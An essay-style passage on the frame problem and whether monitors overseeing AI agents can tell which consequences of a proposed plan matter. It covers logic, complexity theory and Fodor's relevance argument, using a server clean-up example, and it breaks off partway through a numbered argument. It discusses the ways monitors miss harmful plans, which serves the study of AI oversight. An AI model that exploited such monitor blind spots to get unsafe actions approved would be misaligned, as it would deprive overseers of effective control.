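# The frame problem and whether AI monitors can judge which consequences of a plan matter

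## What the frame problem is and what a monitor is asked to do

The frame problem is how a reasoner can work out what an action changes without also working through everything it leaves unchanged. The problem began in mathematical logic. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), when they tried to describe the effects of everyday actions precisely enough for a program to reason about them. Philosophers later used the term for the wider problem of how anything that thinks can find the few facts that matter to what it is doing, among all the facts it has.

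The wider question now also arises in engineering. AI agents carry out long tasks on real computer systems, and a developer who does not fully trust an agent can put a second program, a monitor, between the agent and the system. The monitor reviews each action or plan the agent proposes and accepts or rejects it before it runs. Every plan has indefinitely many effects, but only a few are relevant to whether it is acceptable. If the frame problem is as hard as some philosophers have thought, we have reason to doubt that a monitor can find those few in the time it has.

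### Twelve effects of one plan

Suppose a research group shares a server. One afternoon a researcher tells an AI agent to free 200 GB on it before tonight's training run. The agent searches the disk and proposes to delete a folder of old checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through its training), compress last year's logs and move a dataset to a second disk. If the monitor accepts the plan, these are some of the things that will happen:

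- The main disk gains about 210 GB of free space.
- Processor load rises for twenty minutes while the logs compress.
- The compressed logs carry today's date and a new file ending.
- The second disk fills to 71 percent.
- A fan in the server rack speeds up.
- A colleague's job, which starts at 2 a.m. and reads the dataset at its old path, stops with an error.
- Tonight's backup finishes a little sooner.
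- The index for searching files is out of date until morning.
- The checkpoints cease to exist, although a lawyer's email to another department has placed them under a legal hold, an instruction to keep material that a court may want as evidence.
- The group's chart of disk usage shows a sharp drop.
- Anyone who wants to read an old log has to unpack it first.
- The server's own activity record grows by a few hundred lines.

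Of these twelve consequences, only the failure of the colleague's job and the loss of the checkpoints affect the verdict. Twelve is an arbitrary place to stop, since the list has no natural end. The plan leaves even more things unchanged, such as passwords, other people's files and the building's telephone number.

The agent's success would not reveal either problem, since the disk has its 200 GB and tonight's run starts on time. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) says more generally that side effects often harm an agent's surroundings without stopping it from finishing its task, and that designers typically find them hard to identify in advance.

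To judge a plan well, the monitor has to predict its effects, pick out the ones that matter, and weigh those against the reasons for going ahead. Weighing is the most familiar step. If the colleague's job is a five-minute test that anyone can rerun, tonight's training may be worth more than the job. If it is the last stage of a month's experiment, the training probably isn't worth more. The legal hold outweighs almost any reason for going ahead.

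Predicting a plan's consequences and selecting the ones that matter are separate tasks, though they are easily confused. In the checkpoints example, any monitor that can read the delete command can predict that the files will be gone. It may still accept the plan, because the fact that makes the deletion unacceptable is in a mailbox and has no obvious connection with disk space. The 2020 paper on side effects makes the same distinction with a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that the scratch is undesirable.

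A monitor that simply counted a plan's changes and rejected plans with many, without selecting which consequences matter, would go wrong on the server. Compressing the logs alters thousands of files and hurts nobody, while the deletion removes a single folder. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considers a similar idea for agents, a penalty on "change to the environment", and notes that the hard part is formalising what counts as change. It also remarks in a footnote that the trouble with side effects seems related to the frame problem.

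The frame problem is mainly about selecting which consequences matter, but it also affects prediction. The move changes a path, a script contains the old path, and the colleague's job fails when the script runs at 2 a.m. A general description of what moving a file does would not mention this failure. A monitor can't follow every chain of effects like this one before tonight, but it will miss this failure if it follows none, so it has to make some choice about what matters while it is still predicting.

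### The problem in logic

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that some strategy will reach its goal. They described the world with situations and fluents. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. A fluent is a property that can differ from one situation to the next, such as whether it is raining in a given place or which disk on the server holds the dataset. An action leads from one situation to another.

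McCarthy and Hayes gave the example of a person who looks up another's number in the telephone book and dials it. They wrote down the premises one would expect: the caller has a telephone book and a telephone, the book lists the number, the other person is at home, looking a number up tells the caller what it is, and dialling the number of someone who is at home leads to a conversation. It does not follow that the two will be in conversation, because the premises don't establish that the caller still has the telephone after consulting the book, or that the other person is still at home. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding both facts to the premise about looking numbers up, but conceded that the additions were ad hoc. They observed that with *n* actions and *m* fluents, one might have to write *mn* such conditions.

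The standard textbook illustration is simpler, and appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Object A is red and stands in the house. There are two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

Someone paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. Any person would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden. Classical logic delivers only the garden, because the rules do not exclude the possibility that moving A changed its colour. To get the missing conclusion one has to add what McCarthy and Hayes called frame axioms, statements of what an action does not change:

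- If x had colour c before Move(x, p), it has colour c afterwards.
- If x had position p before Paint(x, c), it has position p afterwards.

Two actions and two properties make four pairs, of which two are real effects and two need frame axioms. In general, M actions and N properties need almost MN axioms, since most actions leave most properties alone. A server with 100 commands and 10,000 properties worth tracking would need close to a million axioms, nearly all of them as obvious as "copying a file does not change the administrator's password".

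One would rather write a single default rule instead, that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic doesn't allow such a rule, because the rule has an open-ended set of exceptions and a new premise can never remove a conclusion. For example, the rule would imply that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, but we would have to withdraw that conclusion on learning that the object was moved into a pot of paint. Logicians have since built systems that allow such defaults, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical form of the problem as more or less solved.

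Two related problems are closer to what goes wrong on the server. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes the ramification problem as the dual of the frame problem: how to avoid listing everything that an action changes, directly or indirectly, in every context. The colleague's failed job is a ramification. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to have its normal effect. McCarthy and Hayes had already encountered this problem in their telephone example: the page with the number may be missing, the caller may be blind, someone may have inked out the number, or the exchange may be down. They offered only tentative ideas for a remedy, but they insisted on the importance of "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong".

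These old categories still fit the mistakes language models make. *ProRAC* (2025) presents a method in which a language model works out the state of the world one action at a time, and it examines the errors that remain. The models lost track of the state of objects, overlooked indirect effects, and sometimes left out preconditions and effects stated in the problem description. The paper relates these errors to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. DeepSeek-V3, the best model it tested, is now well behind the frontier, so the kinds of error are more informative than their frequency. All of them are failures of prediction in problems that state the facts a solver needs, whereas no problem statement the monitor receives includes the lawyer's email.

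### From logic to relevance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1980s essay *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates the frame problem with a fable about three robots, each of which fails in a different way. The fable has become the best-known account of the problem.

The robot R1 has to look after itself. Its spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room, where a time bomb will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key, and plans to pull the wagon out. It gets the battery out before the explosion, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact stored but has not inferred that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

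The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces both the intended effects and the side effects of its plans. In the same situation, R1D1 forms the same plan, but the bomb explodes while it is still deducing the effects. By then it had just proved that pulling the wagon out would not change the colour of the walls, and had started a proof about how many times the wheels would turn.

So the designers decide that the robot must distinguish relevant implications from irrelevant ones. They devise a way of tagging each implication and install it in R2D1, which sits outside the door and does nothing. The designers shout at it to act. It replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant and adding each new one to a list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

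R2D1 is the robot most relevant to monitors, because the natural first design for a monitor repeats its mistake. A program that lists a plan's effects and checks whether each one matters has already spent computation on every effect. Dennett cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to explain why adding axioms about relevance does not solve this problem for a deductive system. Each axiom allows more theorems and removes none, so the system still derives all the useless conclusions, plus new ones stating that they are useless. Dennett wants a system that ignores most of what it knows and works with a well-chosen part of it, without going through all of it to choose that part.

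Dennett argues that the robots would still have a problem if they could forecast perfectly. He supposes that R1D1 knows the probability of everything its actions could bring about, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. The robot still has to find that last number among all the others before the bomb goes off. A set of predictions can therefore be complete and correct without identifying which ones matter. Much the same is true of the server. A flawless simulation of the disk after the clean-up would record a missing path somewhere in a very long file, and a monitor would still have to find it.

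Dennett knew that he was stretching the term. He distinguished the narrow problem from the broader one, which Hayes had called "the whole pudding", and used "frame problem" for the broader one. McCarthy (1985), in his *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, proposed to keep "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he thought the new logics had essentially solved, and to find another name for the rest. He liked "the prediction problem", which the AI researcher Drew McDermott had suggested. The proposal was sensible as terminology, but "prediction" covers only part of the problem Dennett meant, as the example of the perfect probabilities shows.

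The philosophers' usage became standard in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains their concern with the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot has to update its record of where the cup is, but not its records of the room temperature or the teapot. But if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Many AI programs of the period followed what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy of revising the records of what has changed and leaving the rest alone. This strategy is fast, but it misses the spoon. A monitor that updates the location of the dataset and leaves its other records alone will miss the colleague's job in the same way, because it will never check the job scheduler.

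The designer also cannot settle in advance which consequences of taking the cup are worth checking, because that depends on the task. It matters to a robot making tea that the cup can now be filled, and to a robot cleaning the cupboard that the shelf under the cup is now bare. Similarly, the second disk being at 71 percent is trivial this afternoon but would matter if another group needed half of that disk tomorrow. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as explaining how a system without magical powers can think and act with sensitivity to context-dependent relevance. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that anything a reasoner believes might turn out to be relevant to the question it is considering. More recently, *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turned the frame problem into a test prompt in ordinary language.

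The name "frame problem" covers three problems. The technical problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The computational problem is how to work out an action's consequences without checking everything the action does not affect. The relevance problem is how a reasoner finds the facts and effects that matter without examining all the others.

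On the server, solving the technical problem means a programmer doesn't have to write that compressing a log doesn't change any passwords. Solving the computational problem lets the monitor update its description of the disk without checking ten million files. The lawyer's email is an example of the relevance problem, and a monitor could solve the other two problems without solving this one.

### Checking a plan instead of making one

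Dennett's robots have to think of a plan, check it and carry it out. A monitor only has to check the plan the agent has already picked, so it does not search through the many possible ways of freeing 200 GB.

McCarthy and Hayes had in mind a checker of this kind as well as a planner. Their "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", checks whether the proof steps an experimenter gives it are correct. It does not look for strategies or for proofs that a strategy will work. In his 1985 notes on Dennett, McCarthy suggested that such a program could check the argument that a certain series of trips to the refrigerator will produce a midnight snack, but added that even the Missouri program "isn't easy".

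A monitor has a harder job than the Missouri program in one respect. The Missouri program only has to check an argument that the plan will reach its goal. The agent on the server could prove that its three steps will free 200 GB, and the proof would contain nothing about the colleague or the lawyer. The monitor can correctly reject a plan once it finds one decisive effect, but accepting the plan is correct only if no such effect exists, and a list of harmless effects can't establish that, however long it is.

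A monitor does have an advantage over R1, which had to act or lose its battery. If the monitor cannot settle a question, it can reject the plan, and the agent or a person can then look for another way. This partly avoids the frame problem, because a monitor need not understand everything about a plan if it can recognise the plans it does not understand. But refusing has drawbacks too, since tonight's run will not start if nobody frees the space.

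A monitor can therefore err by accepting a plan it should have rejected (a miss) or by rejecting a plan it should have accepted (a false alarm). Avoiding only one kind of error is trivial, since a monitor can avoid every miss by rejecting all plans, or every false alarm by accepting them all. One kind is usually more harmful than the other. On the server, a false alarm means somebody spends an hour sorting files by hand, while a miss may permanently destroy evidence in a lawsuit.

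Elementary decision theory gives the point at which a monitor should refuse. Let *p* be the probability that the plan deserves rejection, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Accepting costs *pM* on average and rejecting costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so rejection is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm wastes one hour of work and a miss does damage equivalent to losing two hundred, the monitor should stop any plan whose probability of being harmful is above 1/201, or about half of one percent, even if the plan is very probably fine.

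How far one can push this depends on how rare bad plans are. Suppose 10 plans in 10,000 deserve rejection, and the monitor catches all ten but also stops 5 percent of the others. That makes about 500 false alarms, or fifty for every real catch. On the figures above, this is still worthwhile, since it takes 500 hours to save 2,000. But the person who reviews the rejections finds nothing wrong in fifty cases out of fifty-one, and I would not count on them to read the remaining one carefully.

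The formula also takes *p* as given, but the accuracy of *p* depends on the facts used to estimate it. If the estimate leaves out the lawyer's email, the clean-up looks like any other, and a sensible value might be one in a thousand, well under the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to stop this plan would stop nearly every deletion on the server, because without the email nothing distinguishes this one from the rest.

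## The view that formal checking is enough once the vocabulary is fixed

A designer can remove much of this difficulty by deciding beforehand which facts matter. The designer fixes a vocabulary, which is a finite list of the actions the agent can take and the facts those actions can change (called fluents), and marks some fluents as protected. A program can then use logic and bookkeeping, without a theory of relevance, to work out what a plan does to each protected fluent, and accept the plan only if it preserves them all.

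Frame axioms used to make the bookkeeping look hopeless. A modest server with 50 actions and 200 fluents has 10,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 100 pairs are real effects and the other 9,900 each need a frame axiom. Each new action adds another 198 axioms.

### One axiom for each fluent

The remedy is to list, for each fluent, the actions that can change it, instead of listing, for each action, everything it leaves unchanged. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* traces the idea to Andrew Haas in 1987 and illustrates it with a robot. If the robot was holding an object before an action and is not holding it afterwards, the action was putting that object down. It follows that the robot is still holding the object after walking, painting or talking, and nobody has to write a separate axiom saying so for each action.

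The logician Ray Reiter gave the idea its standard form in 1991, the successor state axiom. Each fluent *F* gets one:

*F*(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*a*, *s*) ∨ (*F*(*s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*a*, *s*))

Here do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. The condition γ⁺ covers every way *a* can make *F* true, and γ⁻ covers every way *a* can make it false. In words, *F* holds after the action if and only if either the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false. The server needs 200 of these axioms, plus 50 that state when each action is possible, for a total of 250 statements instead of nearly 10,000.

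For the location of a file *x*, the axiom could be:

At(*x*, *p*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = move(*x*, *p*) ∨ (At(*x*, *p*, *s*) ∧ *a* ≠ delete(*x*) ∧ *a* does not move *x* to another place)

Suppose the designer has protected two facts, that the dataset is at its old path and that the password file is in its usual place. The agent proposes the same three-step clean-up as before. The program checks each fact by working backwards from the last step. That step moves the dataset to the second disk, so the dataset won't be at its old path and the monitor rejects the plan. The last step doesn't move or delete the password file, so the file will be in place afterwards if it was there before. The same is true of the two earlier steps, so the program only needs to check whether the file is there now.

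This way of working backwards is called regression. The alternative, progression, updates a description of the starting state one action at a time. *ProRAC* notes that regression becomes unmanageable for very long plans, whereas a program that has progressed a state can answer many questions about it with no extra computation. For short plans, though, regression has an advantage that Dennett's robots lacked, because it considers only what the axioms for the protected fluents mention and so ignores facts such as the colour of the walls.

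The program should check the protected fluents after every step, not just at the end. A plan might switch off the nightly backup and later switch it on again, and a check of the final state alone would miss this. *Computational Complexity of Planning with Temporal Goals*, by Baral, Kreinovich and Trejo, studies goals that require certain fluents to stay true at all times. Even if the designer protected all 200 fluents, a three-step plan would need only 600 checks.

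Unlike a list of harmless effects, this monitor can prove that the plan has no decisive effect on the fluents it covers, because each axiom includes all the ways its fluent can change. The proof can be trusted only if the axioms are in fact complete. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the assumptions behind Reiter's method "hugely and implausibly bold", since they require knowing every possible cause of a given effect, or every event that actually operates on the situation. On the server, a forgotten script that tidies the disk at midnight would make them false. An engineer can reduce this risk, for example by letting only one program write to the disk, but the guarantee then depends on that restriction as well as on the logic.

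### Defaults and indirect effects

Reiter stayed within classical logic, but other researchers built non-monotonic logics, which allow default rules. One of these is McCarthy's circumscription. Applied to the frame problem, it selects the courses of events that fit the premises with the fewest changes. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a simple story in which this goes wrong. Fred is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at him. In the natural version, two things change, since the gun becomes loaded and Fred dies. In another version, the gun becomes loaded but unloads itself during the wait, so Fred survives. That is also two changes, so counting changes gives no reason to prefer either version. Lormand reports two proposed solutions. One is to let defaults hold for as long as possible in order of time, which keeps the gun loaded through the wait. The other is to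 prefer changes that something in the story gives a reason to expect. Reiter's axioms also give the right answer, because the axiom for "loaded" does not include waiting among the things that unload a gun.

Indirect effects need more care. *LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a monkey holding a banana. Any action that moves the monkey also moves the banana, and a designer would rather state this once than repeat it for every way the monkey can move. The paper uses an action language, a formal notation for actions and their effects. In this notation, the designer can write a general law that the banana is wherever the monkey is while the monkey holds it. A similar law for the colleague's job would be that the job can run only while every file it reads is at the path the job expects. If the designer protects the job and lists the paths it reads, a program can deduce that moving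 the dataset will break the job.

Some general laws leave the outcome open. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) mentions a law that at least one of A, B and C is true. If an action makes A false, the law doesn't settle whether B or C becomes true. Suppose a service always runs on one of three machines, and the plan shuts down the one it is using. The service will move to one of the other two, and if one of those also holds the payroll, a monitor has to determine which. Bylander removes the ambiguity by ranking all the facts in advance, so that each action has one result. In practice, someone has to find out how the service behaves.

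The qualification problem gets a similar answer. The designer lists the conditions for each action, for example that moving a file requires enough free space at the destination, and the program treats the list as complete. If a loose cable stops the second disk from responding, the move will fail for a reason that isn't on the list, after the agent has deleted the checkpoints. A monitor can reduce the harm by rechecking the actual state before each irreversible step.

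That leaves the cost of carrying unchanged facts from one step to the next. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential one, which they leave. A program that progresses the whole state still has to apply 200 axioms after each action, and 198 of them will tell it that nothing has happened. The sleeping dog strategy avoids this work by changing only the records an action affects. The planning notation STRIPS works this way. It treats a state as a set of facts, and gives each action a list of conditions, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add:

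new state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

When the dataset is moved, the program deletes one fact, adds another and leaves the rest unchanged. The amount of computation now depends on how much the action changes, not on how many facts the program stores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a robot using this strategy cannot determine that it has revised everything that needed revising. Within a fixed vocabulary it can, provided that the designer's lists are complete. When the cup moves, the program fails to update the location of the spoon inside it only if nobody wrote the law that contents move with their container.

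### Finding a plan and checking one

Most of the discouraging results in planning research concern finding a plan. The best known is Bylander's. He assumes that the world consists of a finite number of true-or-false conditions, that the planner knows the whole starting state, and that every action has definite effects and no indirect ones. Even then, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. This means that the memory needed to solve the problem grows only moderately with the problem's size, but the problem is as hard as any for which this is true, and all known methods can take exponentially long. It remains PSPACE-complete even if every action is limited to two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, it may be somewhat easier, but *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) still lists its exact difficulty as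 an open question.

Part of the trouble is that even the shortest plan can be extremely long. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* gives the example of fluents that serve as the digits of a binary counter, with a single action that adds one. Getting from all zeros to all ones with *n* fluents takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is more than 10⁶⁰ for 200 fluents.

A monitor does not have to search for a plan, because the agent gives it a finished one. Under Bylander's assumptions, the monitor can check the plan by running it in the model, testing each action's conditions, updating the state and looking at the protected fluents. The time this takes grows in proportion to the plan's length. Haslum and Jonsson (1999) note in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that deciding whether a reasonably short plan exists is NP-complete, and problems in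 that class have solutions that may be hard to find but are quick to check. The best computational argument for formal monitors is therefore that they leave the harder task, finding the plan, to the agent.

Checking becomes harder once effects are uncertain. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, ask whether a plan reaches its goal with a probability above some threshold. They assume that the starting state and the probabilities of each action's effects are known. They also assume a compact description of the world that uses fluents instead of listing every possible state, and a plan that is a fixed sequence of actions no longer than that description.

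Littman and colleagues use the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds half the time, and building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. For the plan "dig, dig, build", the chance of having a moat before building is 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. This sum has only two terms, but a plan with twenty uncertain effects can have about a million possible courses of events, and in the worst case there may be no shortcut to adding up their probabilities. Littman and colleagues prove that the problem is PP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether more than half of the possible true/false assignments to a formula's variables make the formula true. Finding a good plan is harder still. It belongs to a class they write as NP^PP, which can be thought of as guessing a plan and then solving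 a PP problem to check it.

A monitor faces the same question if we replace the castle with the loss of a protected fluent and set the threshold at the 1/201 of the earlier example. But the result concerns exact answers, and a monitor can settle for an estimate. Littman and colleagues point out that a program can quickly draw a random next state with the right probabilities, so it can simulate the plan many times and count the failures. About 5,000 runs are enough to estimate a risk of half a percent to within about a tenth of a percentage point, however many fluents there are. If a plan's true risk is very close to the threshold, the estimate may put it on the wrong side, but accepting and rejecting such a plan are nearly equally good on average, so the mistake does little harm. Much rarer disasters need many more runs.

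Most real monitors also don't know everything about the starting state. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* calls a plan secure if it works from every starting state that is possible given what one knows, however its uncertain effects turn out. Checking whether a plan is secure is co-NP-complete, even for a single action with definite effects, provided a program can quickly tell whether an action has a legal outcome. Without that assumption, the problem rises to the class Π₂ᴾ. Secure plans are also called conformant plans, and *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) likewise notes that verifying them remains hard when they are short.

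The difficulty comes from the number of possible starting states. Thirty unknown yes-or-no facts allow about a billion of them, and the plan may fail from only one. Confirming the failure is quick once that state is known, but finding it may take a very long search. The proof of hardness encodes a logical formula in the unknown facts so that the one-step plan is secure exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Checking is still easier than planning here too. Haslum and Jonsson show that finding a plan under incomplete information can require exponential memory if the effects of actions may be unpredictable and depend on the circumstances.

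A monitor can check plans faster if it tolerates some false alarms. It marks every fluent as true, false or unknown, updates the marks at each step of the plan, and rejects the plan if a protected fluent ends up false or unknown. This takes little time and never accepts a plan that could do harm according to the model, but it rejects some harmless plans. Suppose the only copy of a file is on disk 1 or disk 2, and the plan copies both disks to tape and then erases them. The file is certain to end up on the tape, but the monitor has marked each location separately as unknown, so it cannot infer this and rejects the plan.

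These are all worst-case results, and the choice of representation can matter as much as the problem. The same paper on knowledge-state planning discusses a puzzle in which one of several packages contains a bomb, and dunking a package in a toilet makes it safe. Describing the possible states of the world requires a separate initial state for each package that might hold the bomb, while describing what the planner knows requires only one, in which no package is known to be safe. In tests, a solver often handled the second description several orders of magnitude faster, although the solution in both cases is to dunk every package.

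### The choice of vocabulary

The designer's choices therefore affect how long a check takes and limit what it can find. Suppose the server's 200 fluents describe paths, sizes, permissions and running jobs. Even if the plan left the dataset alone, it would still delete the checkpoints under legal hold. The monitor would correctly prove that no protected fluent changes and accept the plan, because the vocabulary has no term for a legal hold.

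The main objection to this view is that whoever chose the vocabulary has already had to judge what matters. One can add a fluent Held(*x*) and a rule against deleting held files, but somebody has to think of them first and enter the contents of the lawyer's email among the starting facts. The next plan may break a software licence or a promise to a collaborator, which this rule would not cover.

One possible answer is to include far more vocabulary than anyone expects to need and let the program discard what is irrelevant. The paper on knowledge-state planning considers whether a program could do this. If the toilets in the bomb puzzle had colours, and there were an action for painting them, colour would have no bearing on safety. A program can often discover this by tracing which fluents appear in the rules for "unsafe", then which appear in the rules for those, until there are no more to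 trace. It can ignore colour because colour never appears. Deciding exactly which fluents are relevant is intractable in general, but tracing can safely exclude many of them. Software can therefore reduce the extra work that an oversized vocabulary creates. If the vocabulary is too small, the program has nothing to trace, because no rule connects the checkpoints to a lawyer.

Logicians justify the assumption that things stay as they are by observing that most actions leave most things unchanged. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this is true only with the right vocabulary, which the logic does not provide. He invented the word "fridgeon", which applies to every particle while his fridge is on and to none while it is off. Switching the fridge on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so a small action changes an astronomical number of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia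 of Philosophy compares the argument with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word true of green things before a certain date and of blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so predictions from past cases also depend on the choice of words.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has replied that fridgeons are no trouble for the logic. A single axiom covers all of them:

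Fridgeon(*x*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = switch on ∨ (Fridgeon(*x*, *s*) ∧ *a* ≠ switch off)

A rule about fridgeons is as short for 10⁸⁰ particles as for one. A program could even store no facts about fridgeons and look at the fridge if asked. Lormand calls fridgeons a "kooky" concept and regards such objections as only superficially related to the original frame problem. He reports that McDermott and Hayes made similar protests. But he also thinks the philosophers' challenges need an answer if human thought is a kind of computation, and he mentions familiar search and memory techniques as the more conservative candidates.

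Shanahan's reply succeeds as a point about logic, but it doesn't answer Fodor's question about which words to choose. That question has practical importance for a monitor, because a legal hold is rather like a fridgeon. A file is on hold if and only if a lawyer in another building has sent a certain email. Sending it changes the status of ten thousand files at once without changing anything on the disk. Someone who knew only about disks would find "on hold" as contrived as "fridgeon", and would have no reason to include one and leave out the other. The difference is that courts care about holds. If a designer tried to keep out silly concepts by their form, for instance by allowing only properties that depend on the file itself, this would also exclude "on hold", the concept that decides the case.

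The objection has less force in a narrow domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that classical AI succeeded in areas such as chess, where the potentially relevant facts are fixed and known in advance. It adds that engineers who only want useful programs, and don't claim to be building human-level intelligence, can disregard the philosophical objections. That holds for a monitor whose agent is only allowed to move files within one folder of scratch data. A monitor for a general-purpose agent is also just an engineering product, but the plans it has to judge can involve anything the agent's users do, so its designer cannot disregard the objections.

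### Language models and the axioms

Language models can relax the fixed vocabulary either by tracking the effects themselves, in ordinary language, or by writing the axioms for a logical program to use.

*ProRAC* tries the former, calling the model separately for each action. People still write the domain description, including the conditions and effects of every action, but in English.

The method solved every problem in a benchmark about stacking blocks, where no plan had more than five steps. On a harder benchmark with up to 19 steps, the results were mixed. In a domain called Mystery, the method raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on questions about effects from 52 to 100 percent, but in one called Visitall it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the whole state from 80 to 53 percent. The paper suggests that this drop occurred because Visitall problems list every connection between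 locations, and the models struggle to extract the relevant facts from so much text.

The remaining failures of persistence and ramification were often simple. Models would change their description of an unrelated object after an action. When an action moved a block from the top of another block to the table, models recorded that nothing was on the moved block but missed that nothing was now on the lower one. A program that applies successor state axioms never changes the description of an unrelated object, and it misses an indirect effect only if the axioms omit it. If a model can supply the axioms for such a program to apply, there seems little reason to give up that reliability in a monitor.

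Ishay and Lee tested that division of labour on thirty puzzles, many of them variants of the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. A language model chose the vocabulary, wrote down the relevant knowledge in English and translated it into an action language. A solver then did the reasoning, and the model used the solver's output to revise its work. The programs gave correct answers to five puzzles before revision and fifteen after it. The others needed corrections by hand, on average about two or three each.

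Models from 2024 often failed at the translation, and newer ones should do better. In the more interesting step before it, the model had to write down that a crossing reduces the number of people on the bank the boat leaves, which the puzzle does not mention. Ishay and Lee use a model for this because listing such knowledge by hand is tedious and people leave things out. In the server example, the model would have to write down that a file can be under legal hold and that a mailbox is the place to check. The solver cannot detect that this information is missing, since it uses only the terms it receives.

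## The view that relevance cannot be computed

A program with a fixed vocabulary is fast because it checks nothing outside that vocabulary, which is also why it misses the legal hold. Jerry Fodor thought every program faces this trade-off. He could see how a program might be quick by drawing on limited information, or find whatever happens to matter by drawing on everything, but not how a single process could do both. If he was right, a richer vocabulary would only change which plans the monitor gets wrong.

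### Modules and general thought

Fodor arrived at the trade-off by comparing perception with thought. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads on two equal lines make one look longer than the other, even after the viewer measures them. Evidently the visual system does not use everything the viewer knows. Reflexes have the same limitation. A person blinks when a friend jabs a finger at their eye, even if they trust the friend. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) calls such processes encapsulated and calls a system that works this way a module. A module is like a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can consult that database and its current input, but not everything the person knows. This limitation helps animals survive because it stops their hopes from changing what they see.

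A monitor that checks 200 protected fluents and has no access to the company's mail is a module in this sense.

Thinking does not seem to work like this. A chess player's next move depends on whether she is trying to win, what she believes about the position, and what she thinks her opponent believes about her. Fodor compares such thinking to scientific discovery, where evidence for a theory may come from any field. He calls it isotropic, meaning that any fact the thinker has may bear on any question. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, quote his slogan that "our botany constrains our astronomy" and add examples of their own. When biologists rediscovered Mendel's work on heredity, they took it for a rival to Darwin's theory and only later saw how it bore on evolution. Nobody would have guessed beforehand that the structure of the solar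 system was relevant to the structure of the atom.

The legal hold works in the same way. Suppose the lawyer has emailed instructions to keep all records of a project called Alder. The checkpoint folder is called run_0417, and nothing in it mentions Alder, but a planning note from the spring records that the April runs were for that project. Nobody would put the email or the note on a list of facts about disks, and neither bears on the clean-up by itself. Together with the folder's name, they decide the verdict by showing that the hold covers the folder.

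Fodor also calls this kind of thinking Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that evidence bears on our beliefs as a whole, not on each one separately. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains that a Quinean process draws on the whole belief system, for example when someone chooses the view that is simplest and most conservative overall.

To see the difference from isotropy, suppose a plan deletes a folder of checkpoints that are not under any hold. The loss is minor if the monitor has a record of a copy on tape, but serious if the tape drive has reported read errors since March. It is minor after all if a technician traced those errors to a bad cable, but perhaps not if the same technician also approved another drive that failed a week later. The plan deletes the same folder in every case, but how much the deletion matters depends on which overall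 account of the backups is most believable.

### The steps of the argument

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, already suspected that modular systems might be the only ones psychologists had any serious hope of understanding. He turned the suspicion into an argument in a 1987 essay, *Modules, Frames, Fridgeons, Sleeping Dogs, and the Music of the Spheres*, and in a book of 2000, *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*. The 1983 book supplies the claims about isotropic and Quinean thought, the essay adds the difficulty of knowing when to stop, and the later book adds the claims about the form of symbols. Together they give an argument with seven steps:

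1. Judging what to believe or do is isotropic. Any fact the reasoner has may turn out to matter.
2. It is also Quinean. How much a fact matters depends on the reasoner's beliefs as a whole.
3. A computation responds only to the form of its symbols, meaning the parts they contain and the way those parts fit together.
4. The form of a symbol is local. It stays the same whatever other symbols surround it.
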